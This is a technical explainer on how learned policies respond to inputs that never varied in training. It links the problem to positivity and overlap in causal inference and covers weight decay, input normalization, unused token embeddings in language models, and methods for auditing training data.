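# Policies that depend on inputs held constant during training: detecting, bounding and regularizing overlap violations

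## Why training data cannot fix a policy's response to an input that never changed

In machine learning, a policy is a learned rule that maps what a system observes, called its inputs, to what it does. This includes image classifiers, which map images to labels, and language models, which map prompts to continuations. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee et al., 2018) defines a policy as a mapping from states to actions that fully characterises an agent's behaviour. Training adjusts the policy until it does well on a set of recorded or simulated situations, and the training loss measures how badly it does on them.

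Some inputs never change during training. A sensor may never have fired, or every conversation may have opened with the same instructions. The training data then contain no evidence about how the policy should act when that input takes another value, and they do not determine how it will act. Researchers in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions, have long dealt with the same gap in medical and social data. They call it a failure of positivity, or of overlap.

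### A robot with two constant inputs

Suppose a robot that carries parcels along office corridors has three inputs: the clear distance ahead, a numerical site code, and a signal from a wet-floor sensor. It trained only in one dry building, so the site code was always 1 and the sensor signal was always 0. It then works in other buildings, some with wet floors.

The robot should ignore the site code, which is an administrative label, but it should slow down when the sensor fires. In the training log the two inputs look alike, because each is a column with one number repeated. A rule against responding to any input that was constant in training would keep the robot from reacting to the site code, but it would also make the robot ignore the sensor.

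### The linear case

Suppose the robot drives at full speed when the score wx + uz + b is positive and slows down otherwise. Here x is the clear distance in metres, z is one of the constant inputs, w and u are weights, and b is an offset. If z equals c in every training example, the score in training is wx + (uc + b). Every pair (u, b) with the same sum uc + b therefore gives the same scores, actions and loss on the training data.

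Suppose w is 1 and the robot has learned to go at full speed when more than 2 metres are clear, so uc + b = −2. The site code c is 1 throughout training, so the pairs (u, b) = (0, −2), (−2, 0) and (3, −5) all fit the data. In a building with site code 0, the first pair keeps the threshold at 2 metres. The second makes the robot drive at full speed towards anything it is not yet touching, and the third keeps it slow until 5 metres are clear. The wet-floor sensor reads 0 throughout training, which fixes b at −2 and leaves u free. On a wet floor, where c is 1, a weight u of −3 sensibly raises the threshold to 5 metres, a weight of 0 makes the robot ignore the water, and a weight of +1 lowers the threshold to 1 metre, less than on a dry floor.

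Without the offset b, the site code's term must supply the constant that b supplied, so only u = −2 fits the training data. Statisticians would call the weight u identified, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions together leave one possible value. But the assumption that there is no offset is false, so the robot still drives at full speed with almost no clearance in building 0.

A system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations has the same problem. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) use this analogy to define underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. They write that when the training distribution holds too little information to separate a good predictor from one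 that relies on a spurious cue, the failure "corresponds to a lack of positivity". *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) gives an exact condition for linear models. A linear class of functions extends uniquely beyond the data if the matrix of average products of its features is strictly positive definite, which means that no weighted sum of the features is zero on all the data unless every weight is zero. With the features x, z and the constant 1, the sum z − c is zero on every example, so the condition fails.

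### Policies of any form

This argument does not require the score to be linear. The support of the training data is the set of input combinations that training can produce with non-zero probability (for continuous inputs, non-zero probability in every neighbourhood). Training loss is the average E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], where f is the policy, X the input, Y the desired output and ℓ the penalty for a mismatch. Only inputs in the support contribute to this average, so two functions that agree everywhere on the support have the same training loss, however much they differ elsewhere. They also have the same loss on a held-out test set drawn from the same source, so ordinary validation does not reveal the problem.

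More data of the same kind does not help either. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) consider two processes that nearly agree on a training window and diverge outside it. They bound how well any test can identify which process produced a set of noisy data from the window. For at least one of the two processes, the test is correct with probability at most Φ(t/2), where Φ is the normal distribution function and t = √n·ε/σ, with n the number of samples, ε the gap between the processes on the window and σ the noise. A constant input makes the gap exactly zero, so t is zero and the bound is one half, the same as random guessing, however large n is.

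Their simplest experiment shows that the choice of input representation can greatly change a network's error outside the training range without changing its error inside that range. They trained the same small network on the sine function between −π and π, once with the raw number x as input and once with the pair (sin x, cos x). Both versions had an error of 0.3% inside the training range. Between π and 3π, the error was 155.9% with x and 0.3% with (sin x, cos x).

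The same thing happens when language models get prompts that training could not have produced. In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the standard language-model architecture, on strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. When they gave it impossible openings such as "abaa", the completed string still had equal numbers of a's and b's 43.7% of the time. They also used an extra training signal to steer one model towards balancing the letters and another away from it. Both reached the same minimal test loss but behaved very differently on those openings. The researchers attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias, which is whatever makes a training method settle on one of the many rules that fit the data equally well.

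Without restrictions on the functions involved, there is no limit to how large the error can get. *A causal framework* proves that if the true relationship may be any continuous function, and the predictor is used in a region that training never covered, then for any predictor and any number there is a world that would have generated the same training data and in which the predictor's worst-case error exceeds the best achievable one by at least that number. Real corridors are less extreme than the proof allows, but any limit on the error has to be assumed, because the data do not supply one.

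### Positivity, for treatments and for studies

Epidemiologists who want to know what a drug does need records of treated and untreated patients of every kind. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, write the requirement as follows, with A for the treatment and X for the patient's characteristics:

Pr(A = a | X = x) ≥ ε > 0, for each treatment value a and every x that occurs in the population.

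The small number ε keeps the probabilities away from zero. If no patient with a penicillin allergy ever receives penicillin, the average outcome of such patients on the drug is undefined, and estimators that divide by the probability of treatment divide by zero. For a continuous treatment, such as a dose, *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Stochastic Positivity Issues* (2025) states the same condition with a probability density, which must be positive at every dose for every possible patient. The closest analogue to a constant input is a law that applies to everyone. *Methodological Foundations of Modern Causal Inference in Social Science Research* (2024) gives the example of statewide gambling rules, which apply to everyone in the state, so P(A) = 1 and their effect on suicide risk cannot be identified without further assumptions.

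A second version of the condition concerns who gets into a study. Huang (2024), in *Overlap Violations in External Validity*, writes it as 0 < P(S = 1 | X) ≤ 1, where S = 1 means that a person is in the experiment. Every member of the target population must have had some chance of inclusion, given their characteristics X. Huang's example is a cash-transfer trial in Northern Uganda whose participants all had to complete a grant application first. Everyone in the trial was therefore motivated, while motivation varies in the rest of the region. If motivation changes the effect of the money, the trial does not show what the money would do for unmotivated people, even if researchers measured motivation perfectly. Huang stresses that neither more covariates nor later adjustment fixes this.

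The terms carry over to policies like this:

| In causal inference | For a learned policy | For the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Unit, such as a patient | One situation | One moment in a corridor |
| Treatment | The input in question | Wet-floor sensor |
| Characteristics (covariates) | The remaining inputs | Clear distance |
| Outcome under a treatment | The right action at that input value | Safe speed on a wet floor |
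| Inclusion in the study | Appearance in the training data | Being in the training building |
| Target population | Situations met in use | All the buildings it will serve |

For a policy, positivity requires that every input combination met in use had a non-zero chance of appearing in training. An overlap violation is a failure of this condition. The study version of positivity fits policies better than the treatment version because it depends on where the policy will be used. Under the treatment version, a constant site code always violates positivity. But if the robot never leaves building 1, it meets no input combination that training excluded, so the undetermined weight does no harm.

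The literature on policy learning also uses the word "positivity", but for a condition on actions. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) studies systems that learn from logs of an older system's decisions. Positivity there means that the older system had some chance of choosing, in each context, any action the new one might choose. *Positivity-free Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Zhao, Chambaz and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in the same way for medical treatment rules. In both papers, a violation means that the data lack some actions, whereas a constant input means that they lack some input values. The consequences are similar, though. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that a standard learning method can prefer a poor policy to a good one even with infinite data, because averaging over more data does not remove bias.

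### Structural and chance violations

A combination can be missing from the data because it could never have occurred, which makes the violation structural, or because it could have occurred but happened not to. Zivich and colleagues call these deterministic and stochastic violations, and illustrate them with a table of patients in which everyone in one group of 15 was treated. In one imagined population, such patients always receive treatment. In another, 1% of them go untreated, but a sample of 15 would still miss them entirely with probability 0.99 to the power 15, or about 86%. The table is the same in both cases, so only background knowledge can distinguish them.

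The robot's sensor log has the same ambiguity. If the floor is wet in one run in a thousand, a thousand runs will all be dry about 37% of the time, and ten thousand runs almost never will, so collecting more runs in the same building is a remedy. If the robot trained in a simulator with no water, the log will read 0 however many runs are collected. The site code is structural in the same sense, since collecting more runs in building 1 never produces a run in building 2.

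Schnitzer, Talbot and colleagues (2026), in *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?*, hold that no statistical procedure can fix a structural violation, but that extrapolation may overcome a chance one. The distinction is less sharp for policies, because extrapolation relies on an assumed form in both cases. The main difference is that more data can check the assumption only after a chance violation. Zivich and colleagues also list redefining the target population as a response to structural violations, which engineers may overlook because it involves no modelling. For the robot, this means keeping it in building 1.

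Even when an input varies during training, it may vary too little to determine the policy's response. Reizinger and colleagues show that even when every prompt has a non-zero probability, two language models can have almost the same test loss and still differ radically on very rare prompts. This is why the positivity condition uses a lower bound ε instead of only requiring non-zero probability.

### Inputs that are constant only in some situations

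An input is conditionally constant if it varies over the whole dataset but takes a single value once the other inputs, or the label, are fixed. Suppose the robot did meet water in training, but only in the loading bay. The sensor's column then contains plenty of both 0s and 1s, so a check for constant columns doesn't flag it. But the sensor always read 0 in corridors, so the data still don't determine how the robot behaves in a wet corridor.

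*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) studies a case in which each input varies during training only while all the others are zero, but every combination can occur in use. Such data can determine each input's effect if the effects add up, but not if the inputs interact, because the product of any two inputs was zero in every training example. That product is itself a constant input, even though it has no column in the log.

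In another common pattern, two inputs always agree. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example with two binary inputs that are both 0 half the time and both 1 otherwise. In a linear policy, such data determine only the sum of the two weights. If a warning cone stood beside every puddle in training, the robot may have learned to slow down for cones rather than puddles.

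When an input is constant relative to the label, collecting data from more places may not break that constancy. If every puddle in ten buildings has a cone beside it, data from all ten are no better than data from one for separating the cone from the puddle. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) analyses a model in which a spurious feature shifts with the label, by an amount that can differ between environments. If the shift is the same in every environment, no amount of data is enough to identify which part of the input is stable.

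### Three separate questions

Three questions about a policy's response to a constant input are easy to confuse: which response training will produce, which response a given trained policy has, and which response is right.

The result of training depends on inductive bias, including the starting weights and whether the method shrinks unneeded weights. It can also depend on chance. D'Amour and colleagues found that training runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the computer's random choices, produced predictors with equal test performance but different behaviour under stress tests.

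It is much easier to find out what a finished policy does, because anyone with access to it can set the sensor input to 1 and observe the output, even when the floor is dry. An epidemiologist cannot do the same with a patient. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* explains that a person receives only one of two treatments at a given time, so the outcome under the other goes unobserved. The difference follows from a distinction Janzing and colleagues draw between the true features of an object and the numbers fed into the algorithm. They point out that the numbers cause the output whatever the causal relations in the world may be.

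Witty and colleagues did something close to this with an agent trained to play Amidar, a video game in which the player fills in the lines of a grid. They started the agent with one line segment already filled, a position that could never have arisen in training. Although this left the agent slightly nearer to finishing the level, it collected about a tenth of its usual reward. A test like this covers only the values someone thought to try, and its result applies only to the policy tested, so a retrained copy needs its own test.

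The log also doesn't show what the policy should do. The robot may halve its speed when the input reads 1, but deciding whether that is slow enough requires knowledge from outside the data. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, sort the assumptions that statisticians use beyond the support into three groups. Some fix the form of the whole function, for instance as linear. Others carry over a property such as smoothness or monotonicity, for instance that water should never make the robot faster. The rest rely on a mechanism, which for the sensor could be the physics of braking on a wet surface. The assumption that the site code is only a label also comes from outside the data, and it needs checking too. If the buildings with higher codes have polished floors that no other sensor detects, the robot should not ignore the code.

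## What training does to the weights on a constant input

Many pairs of weights u and b fit the robot's training data equally well, but a training run returns only one pair, which a short calculation can identify for a linear policy. The robot's score is still wx + uz + b, where z is the input held at c during training, but x is now the clear distance minus its training average of 4 metres. The robot drives at full speed with probability σ(score), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). If the best fit is again w = 1 with a threshold of 2 metres, the score at the average distance must be 2, so training has to bring uc + b to B = 2. The robot then drives at full speed with probability 0.88 at that distance.

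### The gradient in three cases

Gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, repeatedly changes each weight by −η times its gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. The learning rate η sets the step size. Write gᵢ for the slope of the loss with respect to the score on example i. With the usual loss for yes-or-no decisions, gᵢ is the policy's probability of full speed minus the correct answer, 1 or 0. The chain rule gives

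∂L/∂b = average of gᵢ, and ∂L/∂u = average of gᵢzᵢ.

If zᵢ equals c in every example, then ∂L/∂u = c · ∂L/∂b.

The wet-floor sensor has c = 0, so its weight never receives a gradient and stays at its random starting value. The random seed therefore determines how water affects the robot's speed. A starting weight of 0.3 makes water raise the probability of full speed from 0.88 to 0.91, while a weight of −0.3 makes water lower it to 0.85.

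The site code has c = 1, so its weight moves exactly as far as the offset at every step. In general u moves c times as far as b. From a start at zero, u therefore always equals cb, and the only such pair that fits the data is

u = cB/(1 + c²), b = B/(1 + c²).

This pair also has the smallest sum of squares of all those that fit. With B = 2 and c = 1, both weights are 1. In a building with site code 0, the score at the average distance drops from 2 to 1, and the probability of full speed from 0.88 to 0.73. Half of the intercept has moved to the site code's weight, although the training data contained no evidence that the site code matters.

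How much the weight u absorbs depends on arbitrary choices. If the office manager had numbered the training building 10, u would be 0.20 and b only 0.02, and the probability in building 0 would fall to 0.50. The result also depends on how the other input is represented. If x is the raw distance, as in the previous section, uc + b has to equal −2, so u and b are both −1. At 4 metres of clearance, moving to building 0 then raises the probability from 0.88 to 0.95. The optimizer also affects the result. Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, which cancels the factor c. With a building numbered 10, u and b then both end near 0.18, and the probability in building 0 is 0.55.

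The third case is a centred constant. If the engineers subtract the training average from the site code, the code becomes 0 in every training example. Like the wet-floor sensor's weight, its weight u then gets no gradient, and the offset learns the whole intercept. Building 0 now has an input of −1, so the score there changes by u's random initial value.

### Weight decay and centring

Weight decay multiplies every weight by (1 − ηλ) at each step, where λ sets its strength. If an input is fixed at 0, this removes any response to it that the data do not support. Decay is then the only thing changing the input's weight u, which shrinks to (1 − ηλ)^T times its initial value after T steps.

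For an uncentred site code, it does not. The data change u and cb by the same amount at every step, so they don't affect the difference u − cb. Decay shrinks that difference towards zero, which leads to u = cb from any starting point, the same split of the intercept as before. Decay also makes B slightly smaller. Decay alone removes the influence of the random start and leaves the robot with a probability of about 0.73 in building 0.

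Many training scripts exempt offsets such as b from weight decay. Decay then acts only on u, so the intercept gradually moves into b and u goes to zero. As u shrinks, the gradient of the data loss partly counteracts the decay to preserve the fit, which slows the shrinkage by a factor of 1 + c². For a building numbered 10, u shrinks about a hundred times more slowly than an unused weight.

Combining centring with decay works in all these cases. Centring the site code removes the gradient on u, so decay takes u to zero and the robot behaves the same in every building. But the same happens with the wet-floor sensor, so the robot also learns to ignore water.

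Decay also weakens the response to an input that rarely varies. Suppose the sensor reads 1 in a fraction q of the training examples. At the end of training under plain gradient descent, the loss gradient for u must balance the decay term λu. That gradient is at most q in size, because gᵢ lies between −1 and 1, so u cannot exceed q/λ in size. If one example in a thousand is wet and λ is 0.01, the limit is 0.1. Training then cannot produce the sensible weight of −3 from the previous section, however many examples the log holds.

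Language models show a similar effect. They read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and most tokens are rare. *The Fair Language Model Paradox* (Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero, 2024) reports results for models with 270 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on film reviews at several strengths of weight decay (λ). When λ was raised from 0 to 1, the average training loss rose from 0.051 to 0.068, while a loss that counts every token type equally rose from 0.066 to 0.163. Predicting rare tokens differs from reacting to a rare input, as the robot must, but in both cases the average loss that engineers usually watch shows little of the damage.

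### Dividing by a standard deviation near zero

Reinforcement learning libraries usually include an option to normalize each input by subtracting its running mean and dividing by its running standard deviation. The subtraction is the centring described above. The division is dangerous for a constant input because its standard deviation is zero.

To avoid dividing by zero, the libraries add a small constant. The source code of Stable-Baselines3 computes

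(z − mean) / √(variance + 10⁻⁸)

and clips the result to the range from −10 to 10. For a constant input the denominator is 0.0001. If a sensor that always read 0 now reads 0.001, perhaps because of a slight calibration error, the policy receives 0.001/0.0001 = 10, the largest value it can ever receive. Real water, with a reading of 1, gives the same 10.

Gymnasium uses the same formula and constant without clipping, so a reading of 1 reaches the policy as 10,000. An untrained weight of 0.01 then moves the score by 100. An older version of Gymnasium's wrapper starts the variance at 1 but counts that starting value as only a ten-thousandth of an observation. The variance of an input fixed at 0 is therefore 0.0001/n after n observations, and it reaches 10⁻⁸ after only ten thousand.

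Other defaults vary widely. In version 0.10.2, skrl adds 10⁻⁸ to the standard deviation instead of the variance, so almost any deviation hits its clipping limit of 5. Tianshou's *statistics* module has a constant of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ and clips at 10. ChainerRL's default constant is much larger, 0.01, which turns a deviation of 0.001 into at most 0.1, but ChainerRL doesn't clip by default. The scaler in scikit-learn, a general machine-learning library, avoids the problem by dividing by 1 when an input has zero variance.

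| Library | Denominator for a constant input | Clipping limit | A deviation of 0.001 becomes | A deviation of 1 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-Baselines3 | 0.0001 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Gymnasium | 0.0001 | none | 10 | 10,000 |
| skrl | 0.00000001 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| scikit-learn | 1 | none | 0.001 | 1 |

Weight decay can offset the magnification only if it shrinks the weight by a similar factor. Shrinking the weight by a factor of 10,000 takes about 9.2/(ηλ) steps, or about 3 million steps with a learning rate of η = 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of λ = 0.01.

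If the normalizer keeps updating after training, as Gymnasium's does unless the user switches updates off, the number that stands for "wet" keeps changing while the policy's weights stay the same. After a million dry readings, the first wet one raises the variance to about one millionth, and the policy receives roughly 1,000. By the hundredth wet reading it receives about 100, and by the ten-thousandth about 10. Freezing the statistics keeps the value at 10,000.

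### Networks with more layers

The link between the two gradients holds in a network of any depth for the weights that connect an input to the first layer. Each first-layer neuron has its own u and b, and the layers above only affect the values of gᵢ. If an input is fixed at 0, its first-layer weights all have a gradient of exactly zero, and with decay they all shrink by the same factor. But in a deeper network the formula for u no longer predicts the policy's behaviour, because later layers have their own offsets and the data do not determine how much intercept each first-layer neuron must supply. The argument also applies only to inputs that have their own weights. A convolutional network applies the same weights across an image, so a pixel that was always black passes through weights trained on other pixels.

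The later layers determine how strongly the output reacts to the untrained weights. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves a lower bound on this reaction for two-layer networks without bias terms in which only the first layer learns. The training data vary in some directions and are zero in the others. If ℓ of the d directions are missing and k of the m neurons are active for a given input, the slope of the output along the missing directions is at least √(kℓ/(2md)), with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). With half the directions missing and half the neurons active, this lower bound is about 0.35. When the missing directions greatly outnumber the neurons, a small shift along one fixed direction can flip the network's decision on any data point. Weight decay multiplies the upper bound on the slope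 by (1 − ηλ)^T, and starting from smaller random weights also lowers that bound.

For a single constant input (ℓ = 1), the theorem guarantees the bound with a probability of only 6%. But the same set-up gives a typical slope of √(k/(md)), which is 0.07 for a network with a hundred inputs and half its neurons active. Such a policy hardly reacts when one unused input changes by one unit, but it may react strongly if a normalizer has multiplied the change by 10,000.

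Melamed and colleagues also trained all the weights of a five-layer network on seven points along a line in a plane. With default settings, the boundary between the two classes passed close to the points, so a small step off the line could change the predicted class. Smaller starting weights or a penalty equivalent to weight decay made the boundary nearly perpendicular to the line. This is a toy problem, but the result suggests that the remedies can work in networks deeper than the two-layer ones the theory covers.

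### Tokens that never occur in training

Language models provide evidence on a much larger scale. Each token in a model's vocabulary is effectively an input that is 1 where the token occurs in the text and 0 everywhere else. The weights on that input are the token's embedding, a row in the model's input table. A token that never occurs in training is therefore an input fixed at 0. Such tokens are common because developers often build the vocabulary from different text than they use to train the model.

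Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the decay formula in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*. They trained small four-layer models for 3,000 steps with η = 0.003 and λ = 0.1, using a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, 500 of which never appeared. The formula predicts that the embedding rows of unseen tokens shrink to (1 − 0.0003)^3000, or about 41%, of their starting size. All 500 rows matched this prediction to five significant digits. When they switched off decay for the embeddings, the rows kept their normal size.

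OLMoE-1B-7B, a released model with public training data, has 251 rows of almost zero length in its input table. None of the corresponding tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million training tokens, while every token that did occur in the sample had a row of ordinary length. The sample is only 0.007% of the 5.13 trillion tokens in the training run, so the 251 tokens may have occurred elsewhere in the run. The row lengths are better evidence that most of them did not. For 250 of the rows, the length is between 3.2 × 10⁻¹² and 3.5 × 10⁻¹², about what weight decay alone would produce over the published training schedule. A gradient update would have left a row far longer unless it came very early. The last row is some 200,000 times longer than the others, so it may have received a few updates.

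Weight decay needs a long run to shrink an unused weight substantially, and a short fine-tuning run leaves it almost unchanged. In their own further training of released models, Liu and colleagues used 1,000 steps with a learning rate of at most 0.00002 and the same λ of 0.1, which shrinks an unused weight by at most 0.2%.

Tied weights, where a language model uses one table for both input and output, prevent the shrinkage. The output table has one row per token, and the model uses it to compute the probability of each possible next token. Training lowers the probability of every token that did not come next, so even a token that never occurs gets a gradient on its output row at every step. With tied weights, that row is also the token's input row. Liu and colleagues surveyed 291 model repositories and found near-zero rows for tokens that ordinary text can produce in 67 of the 190 with separate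 tables, but in none of the 101 with tied weights.

But rows of normal length can still be unhelpful, because training can make the rows of unseen tokens more alike. These rows all receive nearly the same gradient, since an unseen token is never the right answer. *To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under plain gradient descent with decay, each step multiplies the distance between two unseen rows by at most 1 − ηλ + ηr²p, where r bounds the length of the last layer's output vector and p is the highest probability the model gives to either token on any training example. Once training makes p small enough, this factor falls below 1 and the rows move closer together at every step. In experiments with AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay that most language models use, unseen rows also became much more alike than seen ones.

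Google's Gemma 3 models, which have tied weights, include 99 tokens that Google left unused so that others could give them a meaning later. In the instruction-tuned model with 1 billion parameters, Lazić and colleagues found that the embeddings of these tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.78, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens. The effect was weaker but still present in the 27-billion-parameter model, where the figures were 0.24 and 0.01. The researchers then fine-tuned the smallest model on logic puzzles. It reached about 90% accuracy in under 500 steps when the symbols were adjectives or letters, but took about 5,000 steps when they were unused tokens. When the researchers trained small models from scratch on such puzzles, freezing all embeddings at their random starting values, which at least keeps the symbols distinct, allowed the models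 to solve puzzles made up entirely of unseen symbols.

A tiny embedding can still produce a strong response. Many language models rescale each token's vector to a standard size before every layer, so a row that has shrunk to a tenth of its size can enter the first layer at nearly the standard size, still pointing in its random direction. The rescaling fails only for vectors so small that the constant in its denominator dominates, as it does for the OLMoE rows.

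Liu and colleagues show that when such a token appears in further training, the effect depends on the model's architecture. In a transformer, attention adds information from earlier tokens, so training proceeds normally unless the token comes first in the text. Gated models such as Mamba multiply their memory of earlier text by a factor that vanishes along with the current token's vector. The gradient on the embedding can then grow by more than 30 orders of magnitude, which overflows the usual gradient-clipping calculation and sets every gradient in the batch to zero. This happened in about 20% of steps when the researchers trained the gated model Nemotron-3-Nano-4B on Telugu text. Clipping the embedding gradients separately from the rest solved the problem. Teams that plan to introduce a missing input later should check for this, because the training program reports no error.

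### Finding unused inputs from the weights alone

Training leaves recognisable marks on unused embeddings, so anyone with a model's weights can look for these embeddings without the training data. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents a detection method based on these marks. For models with separate input and output tables, the method ranks tokens by the length of the input row, since the rows of unseen tokens either decay towards zero or stay at their usually small starting size. For models with tied weights, it averages the rows of some tokens known to be unused and looks for other rows that point in the same direction. It then tests the top 2% of candidates with prompts that would make a model repeat an ordinary token, and confirms a candidate if the model gives it a probability below 1%.

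On the open model OLMo v1.7 7B, these measures correlated strongly with the number of times each token appeared in training, over ten orders of magnitude. The test confirmed 175 of the 993 top candidates, and only 16 more when run on all 49,575 tokens. The results also show that whether an input is unused depends on the training data and not on the vocabulary. GPT-2 and GPT-J share a vocabulary but were trained on different text, and the token "SolidGoldMagikarp", an internet username, failed the test only in GPT-J.

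The ranking works because a vocabulary contains thousands of comparable rows. The robot has only three inputs, so a small weight on one of them doesn't show that the weight went untrained. If its engineers kept the starting weights, they can check whether a first-layer weight equals its starting value times the total decay. A match means the weight never received a gradient. This check would find the wet-floor sensor and a centred site code but miss an uncentred site code, because training moved that weight along with the offset.

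## Finding which inputs were constant

An audit for constant inputs starts with the training log. For example, an uncentred site code that never changed can't be identified from the weights, but in the log its column has the same number in every row. The audit checks single inputs, then combinations of inputs, and then compares the training data with inputs from real use. It ends with a handwritten list of things that are not recorded in any column.

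### Counting the values of each input

For each input, engineers count the distinct values in the training data and how often each one occurs. In the robot's log, these counts show that the site code and the wet-floor sensor were constant.

Sensor readings jitter, so a sensor that never touched water may still record thousands of distinct values between 0 and 0.001. The engineers should round each reading to the smallest difference that matters in the corridor before counting distinct values. They should use raw readings rather than normalized ones, because normalization can amplify the jitter until it looks like ordinary variation. They should count both the time steps and the runs in which each value appears, because one puddle can account for thousands of time steps.

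A count also gives an upper bound on how common an unseen value is likely to be. If a value occurs with probability p in each run, n independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after a thousand dry runs, water could still occur on up to about 0.3% of runs, which is 30 times a year for a robot that makes 10,000 runs a year. The bound holds only if the robot keeps working in the kind of place where it trained.

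Counting misses any input that varies overall but stays constant in some situations.

### Searching for missing combinations

The next step is to tabulate each input against every other input, and against the label if there is one. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of cues that models wrongly rely on, describes a hypothetical set of bird photographs in which every waterbird picture carries a photographer's signature and no landbird picture does. A table of signature against label has two empty cells, which reveals the problem, but only if someone has recorded which pictures are signed. According to the survey, many automatic detection methods assume that some examples lack the cue, so they can't be used here.

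Tables of pairs soon become too many to read. Fifty yes-or-no inputs make 1,225 pairs with 4,900 cells, and 19,600 triples with 156,800 cells. Statisticians have the same problem when they look for groups of patients who never received a treatment, and their search methods carry over. For the robot, the "treatment" is a sensor reading of 1 and the "patients" are runs. Suppose the robot did meet water after all, in 1,000 training runs that each took place either in a corridor or in the loading bay:

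| Place | Shift | Runs | Wet runs | Share wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Day | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| Corridor | Night | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| Loading bay | Day | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Loading bay | Night | 200 | 60 | 30% |

The robot never met a wet corridor at night, but checking place and shift separately would not reveal this. Corridors were wet in 6.7% of runs and the loading bay in 20%, while the day shift had water in 10% of runs and the night shift in 15%. *A discriminative approach for finding and characterizing positivity violations using decision trees* (Karavani, Bak and Shimoni, 2019) shows the same problem with two continuous inputs. Its two groups have similar distributions on each input, yet one quarter of the plane contains only one group.

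The traditional diagnostic is the propensity score, which is the estimated probability of treatment given the other characteristics. Scores near 0 or 1 are a warning, and *Regression and Causality* (2020) suggests that estimates below 0.01 probably indicate a violation. But the estimate depends on the model used to produce it. For example, all 200 runs in a corridor at night were dry, yet a logistic regression with separate effects for place and shift puts the chance of water there at 7.8%. If the regression also includes an interaction between place and shift, the estimate goes to zero. Chatton, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026) also point out in *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?* that extreme scores identify only individuals, so the analyst still has to work out which subgroup they have in common.

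Tree-based searches identify subgroups in which the treatment is rare. A decision tree repeatedly splits the data on one input at a time, so that the treatment is as uniform as possible within each resulting group. Chatton and colleagues describe PoRT (positivity regression trees), an algorithm that grows one tree for each input, then one for each pair, and so on up to a chosen number of inputs, γ. It flags any group that holds more than a fraction α of the data and in which the treatment is rarer than a threshold β. They set β to 5/(√n · ln n), where n is the number of records.

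For the robot's 1,000 runs, this threshold is 2.3%. PoRT flags nothing in the trees with one input, because their smallest share is 6.7%. The tree with both inputs splits off the corridors at night, which make up a fifth of the data and have a share of 0%, so PoRT flags them. With γ = 1, PoRT would have missed them. PoRT also drops an input from later rounds once it has flagged a group on that input alone, so engineers who find such a group should remove that group from the data and run the search again.

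Karavani and colleagues grow a single tree on all inputs and add two checks on whether a gap arose by chance. First, they grow many more trees, each on a random resample of the data, and record how often a given example lands in a flagged group. Second, they calculate how likely the group's composition would be if the treated records were scattered at random. With 120 wet runs among 1,000, the chance that a random 200 would all be dry is less than one in a trillion. Something kept the corridors dry at night, but we can't tell what it was from this probability. Perhaps the cleaners mop them only by day, in which case a burst pipe could still flood one at night.

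Small groups give many false alarms. Chatton and colleagues searched a survey of 6,224 students for groups in which few or no students reported high religious involvement. They found 14, 13 of them among the 1,175 students who had experienced violence as children. One of these groups had only 12 members, so chance could easily explain its gap. Chatton and colleagues judged the gap they examined unlikely to be structural, since parents' education does not rule out religious involvement.

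All these searches look inside the data and reveal little about where the data end. Oberst, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies*, point out that a case can have a moderate propensity score and still lie outside anything the study covered, because a fitted model returns a probability for any input. If the robot trained with at most 30 metres of clear corridor, a regression will still estimate the chance of water at 80 metres. Their method, OverRule, therefore first finds the smallest region that holds most of the data, by training a classifier to tell real records from points scattered uniformly over the input space. Within that region it then looks for places where every treatment is common enough. It describes both results in short rules, such as "under 30 and female, or married", and a rule of this kind could be included in the robot's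 operating manual.

### Comparing training inputs with inputs from real use

A search through the training log flags many combinations that the robot will never meet in use. To find the ones that matter, engineers can record inputs where the robot will work, mix them with an equal number of training inputs, and train a classifier to predict which inputs came from use. If the classifier is well calibrated, an input that scores 0.99 is 99 times as common in use as in training. A score of 1 means that training never produced the input. Inputs that score near 0 come from training situations that do not occur in use, so they do no harm.

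*Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) proves that under strict overlap, the form of positivity in which the true score always lies between η and 1 − η, no classifier can be right more than a fraction 1 − η of the time. If a classifier reaches 99% accuracy on inputs it did not train on, η can be at most 0.01.

Low accuracy does not rule out that some inputs in use were missing from training. Suppose wet corridors make up 1% of the inputs in use and never occurred in training, while everything else is the same. The best possible classifier is then right 50.5% of the time, barely better than chance. Engineers should therefore sort the inputs by score and look at the highest ones, whatever the overall accuracy is.

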